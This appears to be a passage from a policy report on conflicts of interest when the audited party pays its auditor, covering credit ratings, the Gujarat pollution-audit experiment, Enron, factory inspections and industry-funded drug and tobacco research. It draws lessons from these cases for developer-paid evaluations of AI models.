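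S&P's ratings rose by an average of about 20% of a category, as if it had moved one bond in five up a category. The increase lowered the interest rate on a bond by roughly 0.1 percentage points, saving the issuer about $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. It occurred only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating. Jiang and colleagues concluded that the conflict of interest caused the increase.

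A later paper, *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014), gives a more favorable explanation of the higher ratings. An issuer with a contract may tell the agency things it doesn't tell the public, and some of that information will be good news. If so, those ratings should be justified, and the paper reports evidence that they were. When issuer-paid agencies were more optimistic than investor-paid ones, the companies tended to be more profitable later. Agencies also became relatively better at predicting defaults after they switched to issuer-pays.

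Favoritism and better information could both have raised ratings. Favoritism more easily explains why ratings rose only where the agency or issuer had more to gain, though the issuers that paid the most may also have shared the most information. Having issuers pay seems to have done modest damage to ordinary corporate bond ratings in the 1970s, and it may have made them more accurate.

### Does competition help?

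Officials have often hoped that more competition would make rating agencies more careful. Becker and Milbourn tested this using the growth of Fitch, which for decades had been much smaller than its two rivals. In the median industry, Fitch's share of corporate bond ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007. Fitch grew much faster in some industries than in others, so Becker and Milbourn could compare how S&P's and Moody's ratings changed where Fitch became a serious competitor and where it didn't.

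As Fitch grew, S&P's and Moody's ratings got higher and less informative. In one estimate by Becker and Milbourn, companies with speculative-grade ratings were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies with investment-grade ratings when Fitch's market share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was high. Shopping is unlikely to be the cause, because S&P and Moody's rated almost every corporate bond that Fitch did. Becker and Milbourn discuss the possibility that competition reduced the incumbents' expected future profits, which would mean a smaller R in the inequality above and so less reason to be honest.

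Becker and Milbourn checked whether Fitch had instead grown fastest in industries where defaults were becoming harder to predict, and found that ordinary accounting figures predicted defaults no worse in those industries. But *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) controlled for unobserved differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings. So it remains uncertain whether competition between issuer-paid agencies inflates corporate ratings, and neither paper suggests that it makes them stricter.

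Competition from an agency paid by investors seems to work better. Xia (2014), in the *Journal of Financial Economics*, studied how S&P reacted when Egan-Jones, a small American agency that charged investors, started rating the same companies. The data covered 588 companies between 1999 and 2011, according to the CFA Institute's summary, *Can Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies Improve the Information Quality of Issuer-Paid Rating* (2014). Xia estimated each company's probability of default separately and checked how closely S&P's ratings followed it. S&P's ratings became about three times as responsive to that probability after Egan-Jones began covering the company.

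Egan-Jones might have chosen to cover companies just as more information about them became available, which would have improved S&P's ratings anyway. But S&P seemed to respond only where Egan-Jones's rating was lower than its own. Xia concluded that S&P had become more worried about its reputation, presumably because investors could now see when it was being generous.

In *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, Qin and Zhou (2025) compared Egan-Jones, which is paid by investors, with the three big agencies and found that neither way of charging reliably produced stricter or more accurate ratings. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was less strict and no more accurate. Egan-Jones changed its ratings more often but also reversed those changes more often. A rater that doesn't depend on issuers can apparently be useful even if its ratings are no better than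 the big agencies', because the public can compare the two.

### What happened before the 2008 crisis

The worst failures involved securities built out of other debts. To make a mortgage-backed security, a bank pools thousands of home loans and sells claims on the payments in slices called tranches. The holders of the top tranche get paid first, so it can be much safer than the average loan. A collateralized debt obligation (CDO) does the same with a pool of bonds and other debts, often including the riskier tranches of mortgage-backed securities. A bank arranging a CDO wants the AAA tranche to be as large as possible, because investors will accept a lower return on it.

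Griffin and Tang (2009), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, used data from one big rating agency on 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007. They compared the portion of each CDO that the agency rated AAA with the portion its own model would have rated AAA. The agency departed from its model in the issuer's favor 84% of the time, and on average the AAA portion was larger than the model implied by 12.1% of the whole deal.

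The agency added most to the AAA tranches of the CDOs that did worst under its model. In the worst fifth, the model supported an AAA tranche of 42.6% of the deal, and the agency added another 26.8%. In the best fifth, it added essentially nothing. Griffin and Tang looked for good reasons to overrule the model, but neither the managers' experience nor extra protections such as insurance explained the additions. The CDOs with larger adjustments were also later downgraded more severely, which suggests that the agency should have followed its model.

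The agency also failed to apply its own definition of AAA. Until April 2007, 91.2% of the AAA-rated CDOs met only its standard for AA. In the published version of the paper, Griffin and Tang (2012) concluded that, on average, the AAA tranches had only enough protection for a BBB rating, which is near the bottom of investment grade.

These numbers show that the ratings were too high, but not why. Issuers may have shopped for the most favorable rating, and agencies may also have relaxed their standards to compete with each other. *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, a paper on the same market, reports that Moody's and S&P often disagreed about a CDO's risks yet approved AAA tranches of identical size. Each agency made adjustments beyond its model when its competitor's model was more lenient. Tranches rated AAA by both agencies were more likely to default than those rated AAA by only one. If shopping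 were the whole problem, the tranches with two AAA ratings should have been safer. A second rating gives little reassurance when agencies adjust their ratings to match a more lenient competitor.

The Senate subcommittee reviewed hundreds of thousands of subpoenaed documents from Moody's and S&P, including emails showing that senior managers and rating staff knew the mortgage market was getting worse. The subcommittee found that the agencies still gave top ratings to mortgage-backed securities for months after the housing market had started to collapse (Insurance Journal, 2011). From mid-2007 they downgraded hundreds and then thousands of securities, and the subcommittee called these mass downgrades "the immediate trigger for the financial crisis." Part of the damage came from rules that relied on ratings, because the loss of investment-grade status set off sales.

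Revenue at the rating agency Moody's grew from $457 million in 1997 to $2.26 billion in 2007. Some of its employees later told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress had set up, that the company focused more on revenue and market share after it went public in 2000. At another agency, an analyst wrote that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it."

That email is famous partly because there were few like it. S&P's president told Congress that the SEC had found no evidence of the company lowering its standards to please issuers. The SEC had examined more than two million emails, and Griffin and Tang thought the statement seemed correct as far as the emails went. Some of the failure has innocent explanations. The models depended heavily on assumptions about house prices and about how many borrowers would default together. Some lenders had passed on fraudulent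 information about borrowers, and the Senate subcommittee also blamed a shortage of staff at the agencies. An investor-paid agency with the same assumptions would have made many of the same mistakes. But innocent error doesn't explain well why the agency in Griffin and Tang's data so often overruled its own model, usually in the direction its clients wanted.

### The case for letting issuers pay

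Agencies could charge investors again instead, but the free-riding that helped end that system would be worse now. A rating can spread online within seconds, and investors who see it for free have no reason to subscribe. If an agency keeps its ratings secret to prevent this, small investors who can't afford a subscription will know less than large ones. Bongaerts (2019), in *The Economics of Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies*, modeled competition between issuer-paid and investor-paid agencies. In the model, investor-paid ratings were more accurate, but free-riding was among the reasons they didn't take over the market.

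Bongaerts concluded that investor-paid ratings make society worse off, because two agencies pay to discover the same thing. Xia's results give reason to doubt this, since the duplicate work improved S&P's ratings. But everyone who used S&P's ratings benefited, not just Egan-Jones's subscribers, so subscriptions alone would probably fund too little of this work.

Investors also have a stake in the ratings. A fund that already owns a bond loses money if an agency downgrades it, and may have to sell if the bond drops below investment grade. A fund betting against the bond wants the downgrade. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes research in which people shifted their ratings toward what suited the client's position. The bias was smaller when the rated company had sophisticated investors who might notice it.

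Egan-Jones charged investors for its ratings but still had conflicts of interest. In 2013 the SEC barred it for at least 18 months from rating government and asset-backed securities as an officially recognized agency. The company had overstated its experience when it applied for that status, and two of its analysts had helped rate companies whose securities they owned.

Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, accepts that there is ample evidence of agencies inflating ratings to win business, but denies that removing this incentive would be enough to make ratings accurate. An agency that doesn't need to please issuers may still have no reason to work hard. This is a good objection to the view that independence guarantees quality, but it doesn't support letting issuers choose their raters. Issuers could instead pay into a system that somebody else runs,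 which would avoid the free-rider problem because investors would pay nothing.

### The US plan to have a board assign raters

Mathis and colleagues proposed a system they called "platform-pays," in which a central platform stands between issuers and agencies so that an issuer no longer hires its own rater. In May 2010, the US Senate voted 64 to 35 for a similar plan, an amendment by Senator Al Franken. It would have created a board, with investors in the majority, to choose the agency that gave each complex security its first rating. The board could have used past accuracy to decide which agencies got more work. An issuer could still have bought additional ratings, but it could not have hidden the first one by shopping elsewhere.

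Congress changed the plan in the final version of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law. It required the SEC to study the idea and then set up an assignment system unless the SEC decided that an alternative would be better. The SEC published its study in December 2012 and held a public discussion the following May. It never set up the board, and issuers still choose their raters.

Opponents worried that investors would treat assigned ratings as government-endorsed, and that agencies with a guaranteed supply of work would have less reason to improve. A rating's accuracy is also hard to judge quickly, because a bond may take years to default. But the board never assigned any ratings, so nobody knows how serious these problems would have been. The evidence that assignment can work comes from other settings, including an experiment with environmental auditors in India.

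Other reforms did go ahead. Dodd-Frank required federal agencies to remove ratings from many of their rules, which should reduce demand for high ratings that nobody believes. An SEC rule requires the arrangers of complex securities to make the information they give a hired agency available to other recognized agencies, so a rival can publish a rating the issuer didn't ask for. The rule addresses access to information separately from payment, a distinction that is especially relevant to AI.

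### How well does the comparison fit AI?

Kalkar and colleagues cite the credit-rating failure as a warning about developers that choose and pay for their own evaluations. The comparison fits well in one respect, because there are even fewer leading AI developers than there were big arrangers of subprime securities. A large rating agency could also fall back on thousands of ordinary corporate clients, but an evaluator that specializes in the most advanced models cannot. Mathis and colleagues' result implies that concern for its reputation will therefore do less to keep such an evaluator honest.

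AI evaluators also have less to fear from being wrong than rating agencies do. Defaults are public, so anyone can count how many of an agency's AAA bonds failed, and an agency rates enough bonds for that count to be informative. An evaluator might publish a few reports a year about dangers that may never occur. If nothing bad happens, the model may have been safe, or its users may not have tried to misuse it. If something does happen, people may not be able to trace it to a particular model, let alone to something an evaluator failed to report.

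Suppose a developer pays $500,000 for a test, and a dishonest report has a 1% chance of ever being exposed. By the inequality, the evaluator's reputation would have to be worth more than $50 million for fear of exposure to keep it honest. That is about six times METR's 2025 budget. (METR doesn't take money from developers, so the comparison only indicates size.) Many evaluators' staff chose the work because they fear what AI could do, and this may keep them honest when the money would not. That protection is weaker at a general consulting firm, whose employees may have no particular views about AI.

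Evaluators do have some track record to judge, because once a model is public, other people can test it and find dangerous behavior that a paid evaluator missed. These outside testers could do to paid evaluators what Egan-Jones did to S&P, provided that someone other than the developer funds them.

The comparison with Egan-Jones doesn't hold before a model is released. An agency can rate a company without its permission, using its accounts and the prices of its shares and bonds. An evaluator can't test an unreleased model unless the developer grants access, so a developer can exclude a critical outsider whose presence might improve other evaluators' work. The developer can also commission several evaluations privately and publish only the most favorable one. Even if every evaluator is honest, the public will then get a more positive picture than the full results would give. Requiring developers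 to disclose every evaluation they commission would help with this, as it would have helped with bonds, but it would not give unwelcome evaluators access.

AI developers have so far had less reason than bond issuers did to buy a good grade, because few rules depend on an evaluator's verdict. Evaluations are also usually long reports, which are harder to inflate than a single letter grade. This could change under the FRONTIER AI Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026 that would require large developers to undergo an assessment by a licensed organization every six months. If a company needs a favorable assessment to sell its product and can choose among several licensed assessors, it will have the same reason bond issuers had to look for a lenient one.

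## What happens when companies pay their own auditors and inspectors?

*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Economists worked with the state's pollution regulator to change who hired and paid half of the auditors, then compared the two halves. No regulator has done the same with credit-rating agencies. To find out how often the auditors' reports were false, the economists sent other people to repeat the measurements.

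### Changing who paid the auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat introduced yearly audits for factories with high pollution potential. Each factory hired and paid a private auditor, who had to visit in three different seasons, measure pollutants in the smoke and wastewater, and report the results to the regulator.

The court tried to limit the conflict of interest. Auditors needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. No audit firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify auditors who filed false reports. A factory that failed to submit an audit could lose its water and electricity.

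Audit prices suggested that these rules weren't working. Duflo and colleagues estimated that a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in their sample, cost roughly 40,000 rupees (about $800). Factories reported paying 24,000 on average, and auditors and factories both said that a report could cost as little as 10,000. At those prices, many auditors can't have been taking all the samples. An auditor who agrees on the report's findings in advance doesn't need to measure anything, so honest auditors were competing on price with people who skipped the work.

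The experiment covered all 473 eligible factories in the regions around Gujarat's two largest cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. For about half of them, chosen at random, it changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
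- Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The more accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges also took repeat readings at factories still under the old system. About 44 of every 100 readings there were over the legal limit, but auditors reported only about 15 as over it. At factories under the new system, about 38 in 100 were over the limit and auditors reported 33. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%.

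The auditors' false readings also tended to fall just below the limit. For airborne particles, 73% of the auditors' readings under the old system were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. A reading just below the limit was presumably less likely to attract attention than a very low one.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms reported more violations at the factories where the new rules applied. The reform therefore didn't depend on finding more honest auditors. At least in Gujarat, most of the bias disappeared when the incentives changed, even though some psychologists have argued that auditors who are deeply involved with a client cannot stay impartial even if they want to.

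The factories responded by cutting their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the research network that supported the experiment, reports this as a 28% drop. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a factory exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but in under 10% of cases where the excess was less than half the limit. Accurate reports therefore reduced pollution mainly where factories were likely to be punished severely. An accurate report on an AI model may likewise have little effect if nobody can penalize the developer.

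### Which of the four changes worked?

The experiment can't show which part of the reform worked, because every factory in the reformed group got the whole package. Duflo and colleagues had too few factories to test each part separately, and they expected some parts to fail alone. If a central fund pays the auditors but factories still choose them, factories can look for a lenient one. If the regulator assigns auditors but doesn't fix the fee, the fee may not cover the cost of the audit. Auditors who get higher pay but no checks can keep the extra money or pass some of it back to the factory. Repeat checks do little if a reputation for leniency still wins auditors clients.

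Two comparisons hint at the separate effects. The pollution auditors reported rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began. At factories under the old system, auditors also became more accurate after a college had recently checked one of their clients in that group. Neither comparison was randomized, but both suggest that removing the factory's power over the auditor accounted for only part of the improvement.

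The Gujarat experiment therefore doesn't prove that a central fund makes evaluators honest. It is also weak evidence about what happens when the inspected companies finance such a fund, because the researchers raised the money themselves. When Gujarat introduced random assignment across the state in 2015, it made factories pay a fixed price for audits. Software now picks the auditor, so neither the auditors nor the regulator's staff can influence the choice. According to the researchers' grant report on Grantome, the state also began paying the auditors centrally. The statewide system is closer to what reformers want for AI, but the 80% figure comes from the earlier experiment. Duflo and colleagues warn that the effects could weaken over time, for example if the people doing the repeat checks began colluding with auditors.

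The reform also cost more than the old audits. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the extra cost at $1,300 per factory, including the factories' spending on pollution control, and the benefits of cleaner air and water at $7,300.

A second team can check some AI evaluations by repeating them. For example, it could rerun a test of whether a model helps with hacking, as long as the developer gives it access to the same version. A judgment about whether a company's managers take safety seriously would be much harder to check, because two careful, competent people could disagree about it.

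### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Financial auditors check a company's accounts on behalf of investors, but the company pays them. The best-known failure of this system involved Enron, a Texas energy company that went bankrupt in December 2001. Its auditor was Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms in the world.

Enron paid Andersen, its outside auditor, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, according to figures Brundage and colleagues cite. A U.S. Senate report from July 2002 criticized Enron's board for letting Andersen also provide consulting and internal audit services. Andersen could therefore end up auditing arrangements it had helped design.

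In 2000, Enron began using a set of deals called the Raptors to avoid reporting losses on investments that were falling in value. It set up four entities that promised to cover the losses. For Enron to treat these entities as separate from itself, an independent investor had to put money into each one. A partnership run by Enron's own staff put in $30 million per entity, on the understanding that it would get $40 million back within six months. After that, the entities had little to pay with except Enron's own shares, so Enron was in effect insuring itself.

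Andersen agreed that the partnership's money counted as independent and that Enron could use the entities to offset its losses. When the shares lost value, Andersen helped Enron devise ways to prop up the entities on paper. Within a year Enron had hidden almost $1 billion in losses. In September 2001 Andersen changed its opinion of the accounting, and the correction reduced shareholders' equity by $1.2 billion. Enron was bankrupt less than two months after the correction became public.

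A committee of Enron's board concluded that Andersen had apparently failed to fulfill its professional responsibilities. Andersen called the committee's report "nothing more than a self-review" that shifted blame away from Enron's own leaders, according to CNN Money's *Enron scathed in report* (2002). The Senate report supports both sides to some extent. It faults the board for approving the Raptors despite their obvious risks, but some people at Andersen had evidently seen the problem, and board members said nobody had told them of the firm's repeated concerns about the deals.

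Tech Policy Press concludes that Andersen ignored problems to avoid upsetting a valuable client. Money was probably part of the reason, but Andersen had also initially approved the Raptors, so objecting later would have meant admitting its own mistake. An AI evaluator would be in a similar position if it advised a developer on its safeguards and then tested them, even if it did the advisory work for free.

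The $52 million that Enron paid Andersen, its auditor, was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue of about $9 billion. Some professions treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's income, but a rule like that would not have flagged Enron. Enron was the biggest client of Andersen's Houston office, though, and the partner in charge of the account had far more to lose from offending it than the firm did. A team that evaluates AI models at a large consulting firm could likewise have far more to lose from offending a developer than the firm does.

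Andersen also had an enormous reputation to protect, but the danger of ruin was not enough to make the people on the Enron account say no to the client. In 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice by destroying Enron documents, and it stopped auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had lost nearly all of its business.

### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act changed

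Enron was one of several accounting scandals around that time. PCAOB testimony to the Senate in 2003 described a widespread impression that even a company's outside accountants would help executives "cook the books." In the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the U.S. Congress barred a public company's auditor from also keeping its books, designing its financial information systems or running its internal audits. The auditor can still sell the company tax advice if the board's audit committee approves it, according to the Journal of Accountancy.

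The act also gave the job of hiring the auditor to the audit committee, whose members must be independent directors. Executives no longer formally choose the auditor, though the company still pays. The partner leading an audit must be replaced after five years, but the firm can keep the client indefinitely. Three former SEC chairmen testified in favor of requiring companies to change audit firms regularly, but Congress only ordered a study of the idea.

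Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no enacted reform, in any industry, that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors. Sarbanes-Oxley removed some of the rewards for pleasing a client, but auditors can still lose the audit fee if they are difficult.

### Do fees and long relationships make audits worse?

Tech Policy Press says research on financial auditing shows a systematic bias toward findings that management likes. The research on fees is less consistent.

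*The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management* (Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, 2002) found that companies buying more non-audit services from their auditors were more likely to just meet or slightly beat analysts' profit forecasts. Such results are suspicious, like a pollution reading just below the limit, because the figures may have been adjusted to meet the target. But *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) found that auditors who earned more from these services were no less likely to warn that a financially troubled company might not survive.

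Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004) studied restatements, in which a company admits that its earlier accounts were wrong. They found no significant link between restatements and the fees companies paid their auditor for internal audit or for designing information systems, two of the services that Congress had banned. Companies that paid their auditor more for tax advice had fewer restatements, perhaps because the auditor had learned more about the business. Those that paid more for a miscellaneous group of other services had more restatements.

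The evidence on long relationships between auditors and clients is also mixed. *Audit-Firm Tenure and the Quality of Financial Reports* (Johnson, Khurana and Reynolds, 2002) found lower-quality accounts in the first two or three years with a new audit firm, and no decline after nine or more. A new auditor doesn't yet know where a company's problems are likely to be. But Carey and Simnett (2006) found that individual audit partners in Australia who had been with a client for a long time were less likely to warn that a struggling company might fail. Both findings could be right, since a firm can keep its knowledge of a client while replacing a partner who has become too friendly with it. This would favor rotating the people on an AI evaluation team more often than the organization they work for.

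Researchers disagree partly because they rarely know what an honest audit would have found. Companies also choose their auditors and how much advice to buy, so a company's troubles may affect both its fees and its accounts. In Gujarat, researchers had repeat measurements and random assignment, and found a large effect. The weaker results from accounting may mean that accountants behave better than Gujarat's pollution auditors did, or that their mistakes are harder to detect.

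### Who pays for factory inspections

Clothing brands and other multinationals require their suppliers to follow codes of conduct covering issues such as child labor and fire safety, and they rely on private auditors to check compliance. These audits can fail disastrously. In 2012, auditors certified that a factory in Pakistan met a respected standard for working conditions. A few weeks later, a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some trapped by locked emergency exits and barred windows, which the standard prohibits.

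*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analyzed nearly 17,000 audits of almost 6,000 suppliers in 66 countries, all done by one large auditing company. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when the brand did.

The suppliers who paid for their own audits may have had better factories, and nobody recounted the violations the way the colleges did in Gujarat. Still, the difference is in the same direction as it was there. A brand isn't a perfectly neutral payer either, since it may prefer not to hear about problems at a cheap supplier. But it bears some of the damage if the auditor misses something, because reporters and activists tend to blame the brand. The closest equivalent for AI would be a large customer or an insurer paying for the evaluation.

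Short and colleagues also found fewer reported violations when an auditor had been to the factory before. They expected this, partly because returning auditors tend to look for the same things as last time and may grow close to the managers. Unfamiliarity with a new client seems to be a bigger problem in accounting than in factory inspections, because it can take an audit firm years to understand a client's books.

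Auditors with less experience or training also reported fewer violations. An evaluator that refuses a developer's money and then can't afford to train its staff could therefore miss as many problems as one that is lenient with a client.

### What restrains auditors paid by their clients

Client-paid auditing works tolerably well in much of the economy, and investors still rely on audited accounts. Standards, licensing, inspection and liability help keep auditors honest, though none guarantees it. The Congressional Research Service (2002) noted that government agencies and professional organizations already regulated auditors when Enron failed. Brundage and colleagues add that audits still have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud, and that US inspectors keep finding auditors who follow checklists mechanically and risk missing larger problems. AI evaluation has the beginnings of shared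 standards, but little licensing, inspection or liability.

**Shared standards.** Accountants have detailed rules for audits, which makes it possible to show that an auditor cut corners. AI evaluators have AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. It requires that payment not depend on the results, that evaluators choose their own methods, and that they disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer. These terms are sensible but voluntary. The standard also covers the relationship between the two parties in more detail than the contents of a good evaluation. Brundage and colleagues found no generally accepted criteria detailed enough to establish how much evidence is needed to call an advanced AI system safe.

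**Licensing.** An accountant who signs off on false accounts can lose the right to practice. AI evaluators need no license, and in January 2026 Brundage and colleagues were still only proposing an accreditation program. But licensing does little without some way to catch bad work. Gujarat's auditors could lose their certificates, yet they filed false reports when almost nobody checked.

Sarbanes-Oxley created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which sets standards for auditors of public companies, inspects their work and can punish them. Public companies and brokers fund the board through compulsory fees. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI, where none existed when they wrote. They suggest that it could have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access as the first, the equivalent of Gujarat's repeat readings.

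**Liability.** Investors who lose money after relying on false accounts can sometimes sue the auditor. Nobody has settled how far AI evaluators would be liable for missing a danger. Brundage and colleagues worry that evaluators might refuse to examine the riskiest systems if they could face damages far larger than their fees. A developer might also sue an evaluator over an honest but unwelcome report. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for evaluators who act in good faith and follow good practice, as long as it doesn't leave both the evaluator and the developer free of responsibility. Even without such protection, the threat of a lawsuit would be a weak deterrent for small evaluators, because they couldn't pay the damages after a catastrophe, a condition Shavell calls being "judgment proof".

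## What happens to research and criticism that industry pays for?

A pollution auditor measures what comes out of a smokestack, and a second team can measure it again. Researchers and critics have more freedom than an auditor because they decide what to study, what to compare it with and what to publish. A company that pays them can influence those decisions without anyone reporting a false number. The best evidence on how much that influence matters comes from medicine, where companies pay for many of the trials of their own products.

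### Drug trials that the manufacturer pays for

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), by Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, pooled 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other funders. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion. If 50 out of 100 studies with other funders found that a product worked, we would expect about 64 out of 100 sponsored studies to find the same. Only four of the papers compared findings about side effects, too few to tell whether sponsorship had an effect there.

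Sponsored trials did about as well as others on most items in the standard checklists reviewers use to judge trials, such as whether chance alone decided who got which treatment and how many patients dropped out. They did better at blinding, which means keeping patients and researchers from knowing who is getting which drug. Cochrane concluded that there was an industry bias that the checklists couldn't explain. The review also found that the written conclusions of sponsored studies agreed with their own results less often than those of other studies.

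Some researchers think the gap is mostly innocent. *Treatment Success in Cancer* argues that companies spend millions on early research and take only the most promising drugs to a full trial, so their trials should succeed more often.

Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, tested whether funding affects results by looking at psychiatric drugs that had been compared in separate trials with different funders. Wyeth, which made the antidepressant Effexor, was the sole funder of fourteen trials comparing it with Eli Lilly's Prozac, and Effexor did better in twelve. It did better in only one of the three trials that had other funders. Across all the drugs studied, a drug looked 49% more effective, relative to the other treatments in the trial, when its own manufacturer was involved. Oostrom found that companies do test better drugs, as defenders of industry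 funding say, but that they also pick weaker competitors to test them against. Neither fact can explain the 49% difference, because it comes from comparing trials of the same drug against the same competitors.

### How sponsors get good results without fraud

*Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* reviewed company-funded trials that compared newer antipsychotics with each other. Two doctors read 30 abstracts without knowing who sponsored the trials and judged which drug each one favored. In 27 of them, it was the sponsor's drug. As the title suggests, the trials can't all be right about which drug is best.

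Dosage might explain some of these results. By the mid-1990s there was evidence that risperidone worked best at 4 to 8 milligrams a day, and that higher doses added side effects but no benefit. Trials by its manufacturer used 2 to 6 milligrams, while some competitors' trials allowed up to 12. Trials of olanzapine often capped the dose at 15 milligrams, although 20 was the most effective dose. Such choices could make a competitor's drug look worse without anyone falsifying data. According to the paper, its evidence can't prove that they changed the results.

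A sponsor can also ask an easier question. A "noninferiority" trial tests only whether a drug is not much worse than an existing one. In some of the antipsychotic trials, a drug needed just over 60% of its competitor's effect to count as good enough. Flacco, Manzoli and Rosso (2015), in *Head-to-head randomized trials are mostly industry sponsored*, found that 55 of 57 industry-funded trials of this general type favored the sponsor. An AI developer could similarly pay an evaluator to check whether its new model is more dangerous than one a competitor has already released. An honest evaluator might answer no even if both models are dangerous.

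A sponsor's greatest advantage may be its ability to leave bad results unpublished. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* followed 105 antidepressant trials that companies had registered with the FDA. The agency considered 53 positive and 52 negative or questionable. Journals published all but one of the positive trials and only 25 of the others. Ten of those 25 looked positive in print because the articles left out unfavorable outcomes or changed which outcome counted as the main one. A doctor who read every article would have seen 62 apparent successes in 77 trials, or about 81%, when the FDA had judged only about half of all the trials positive.

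Oostrom estimated that unpublished trials explain about 50% to 90% of the sponsorship effect, depending on how many of them exist. Differences in dosage, trial length and patients explain only about 4%, though that estimate is very imprecise and excludes any differences the data didn't record.

Transparency rules seem to have helped. Since 2005, many medical journals have refused to publish trials that researchers didn't register before enrolling patients, and Oostrom found a smaller sponsorship effect after that. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) found in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* that the share of negative trials reported accurately rose from 11% for older antidepressants to 47% for four newer ones. Other things changed over the same period, so registration may not explain all of the improvement, and 47% is still bad. Researchers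 could measure the problem only because the FDA had a full list of trials, but outsiders have no such list of the evaluations that AI developers commission.

### Does the money matter, or the control?

In medicine, the company that pays for a trial usually runs it. Sismondo (2021) points out in *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* that companies and their contractors design most sponsored trials, analyze the data and draft the articles, even when the listed authors include professors. Sismondo therefore thinks "conflict of interest" is often the wrong description, since the company is pursuing its own interests. Lundh, Krogsbøll and Gøtzsche (2012) found in *Sponsors' participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials* that academics had entered the data without the sponsor or its contractor in only one of 69 industry-sponsored trials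 in *The Lancet*.

If so, many sponsored drug trials are more like a developer's internal tests than an outside evaluation, and the figure of 1.27 may overstate the effect of a fee alone. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* provides weak evidence for this. Results favored the sponsor in 92% of the trials that only industry funded, but in 80% of those that also had other funders. The two groups may have differed in other ways, and 80% is still high.

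An evaluator that chooses its own methods, as the AI Evaluator Forum's standard requires, can avoid the equivalent of an unfair dose in a drug trial. But the developer still decides which evaluations to commission. It could pay for five excellent studies of cyberattacks and none on whether its chatbot makes lonely people more dependent on it.

### Tobacco companies and the science of smoking

Tobacco companies delayed regulation for decades by choosing which research topics to fund. In 1954, after studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, the heads of the biggest American tobacco companies set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later called the Council for Tobacco Research. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* (Braun, Klingelhöfer and colleagues, 2024) reports that the public relations executive John W. Hill convinced the company heads that supporting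 science would be better than shunning it. They could then fund researchers who doubted the link and prolong the controversy.

*Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* (Gilmore, Barry and Fabbri, 2025) describes two kinds of tobacco industry research that came to light when the companies' internal documents became public. Lawyers controlled some of it so that the companies could hide the findings. The companies publicized the rest, which was meant to draw attention away from smoking and studied, for example, other causes of cancer and heart disease. Some of this publicized research was technically sound. Peer reviewers can find mistakes in such a paper, but they can't object that its funder is avoiding the subject of cigarettes.

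A 1998 settlement dissolved the Council for Tobacco Research, and a 2006 court ruling barred American tobacco companies from recreating it, according to *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community*. Some universities stopped taking tobacco money, and some journals stopped publishing industry-funded research. The World Health Organization's tobacco treaty requires governments to protect their health policies from the industry.

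In 2017 Philip Morris International tried again, promising about $80 million a year for 12 years to a new charity, the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World, which would fund research on ending smoking. WHO (2017) refused to work with the foundation and urged governments to do the same, pointing out that Philip Morris was still fighting tobacco control laws in court. The deans of 17 American and Canadian schools of public health also refused, as *Heated tobacco products* recounts. Their fears had some basis, since *Document analysis of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World’s scientific outputs* found that several literature reviews the foundation had paid for relied on industry-funded studies without disclosing this.

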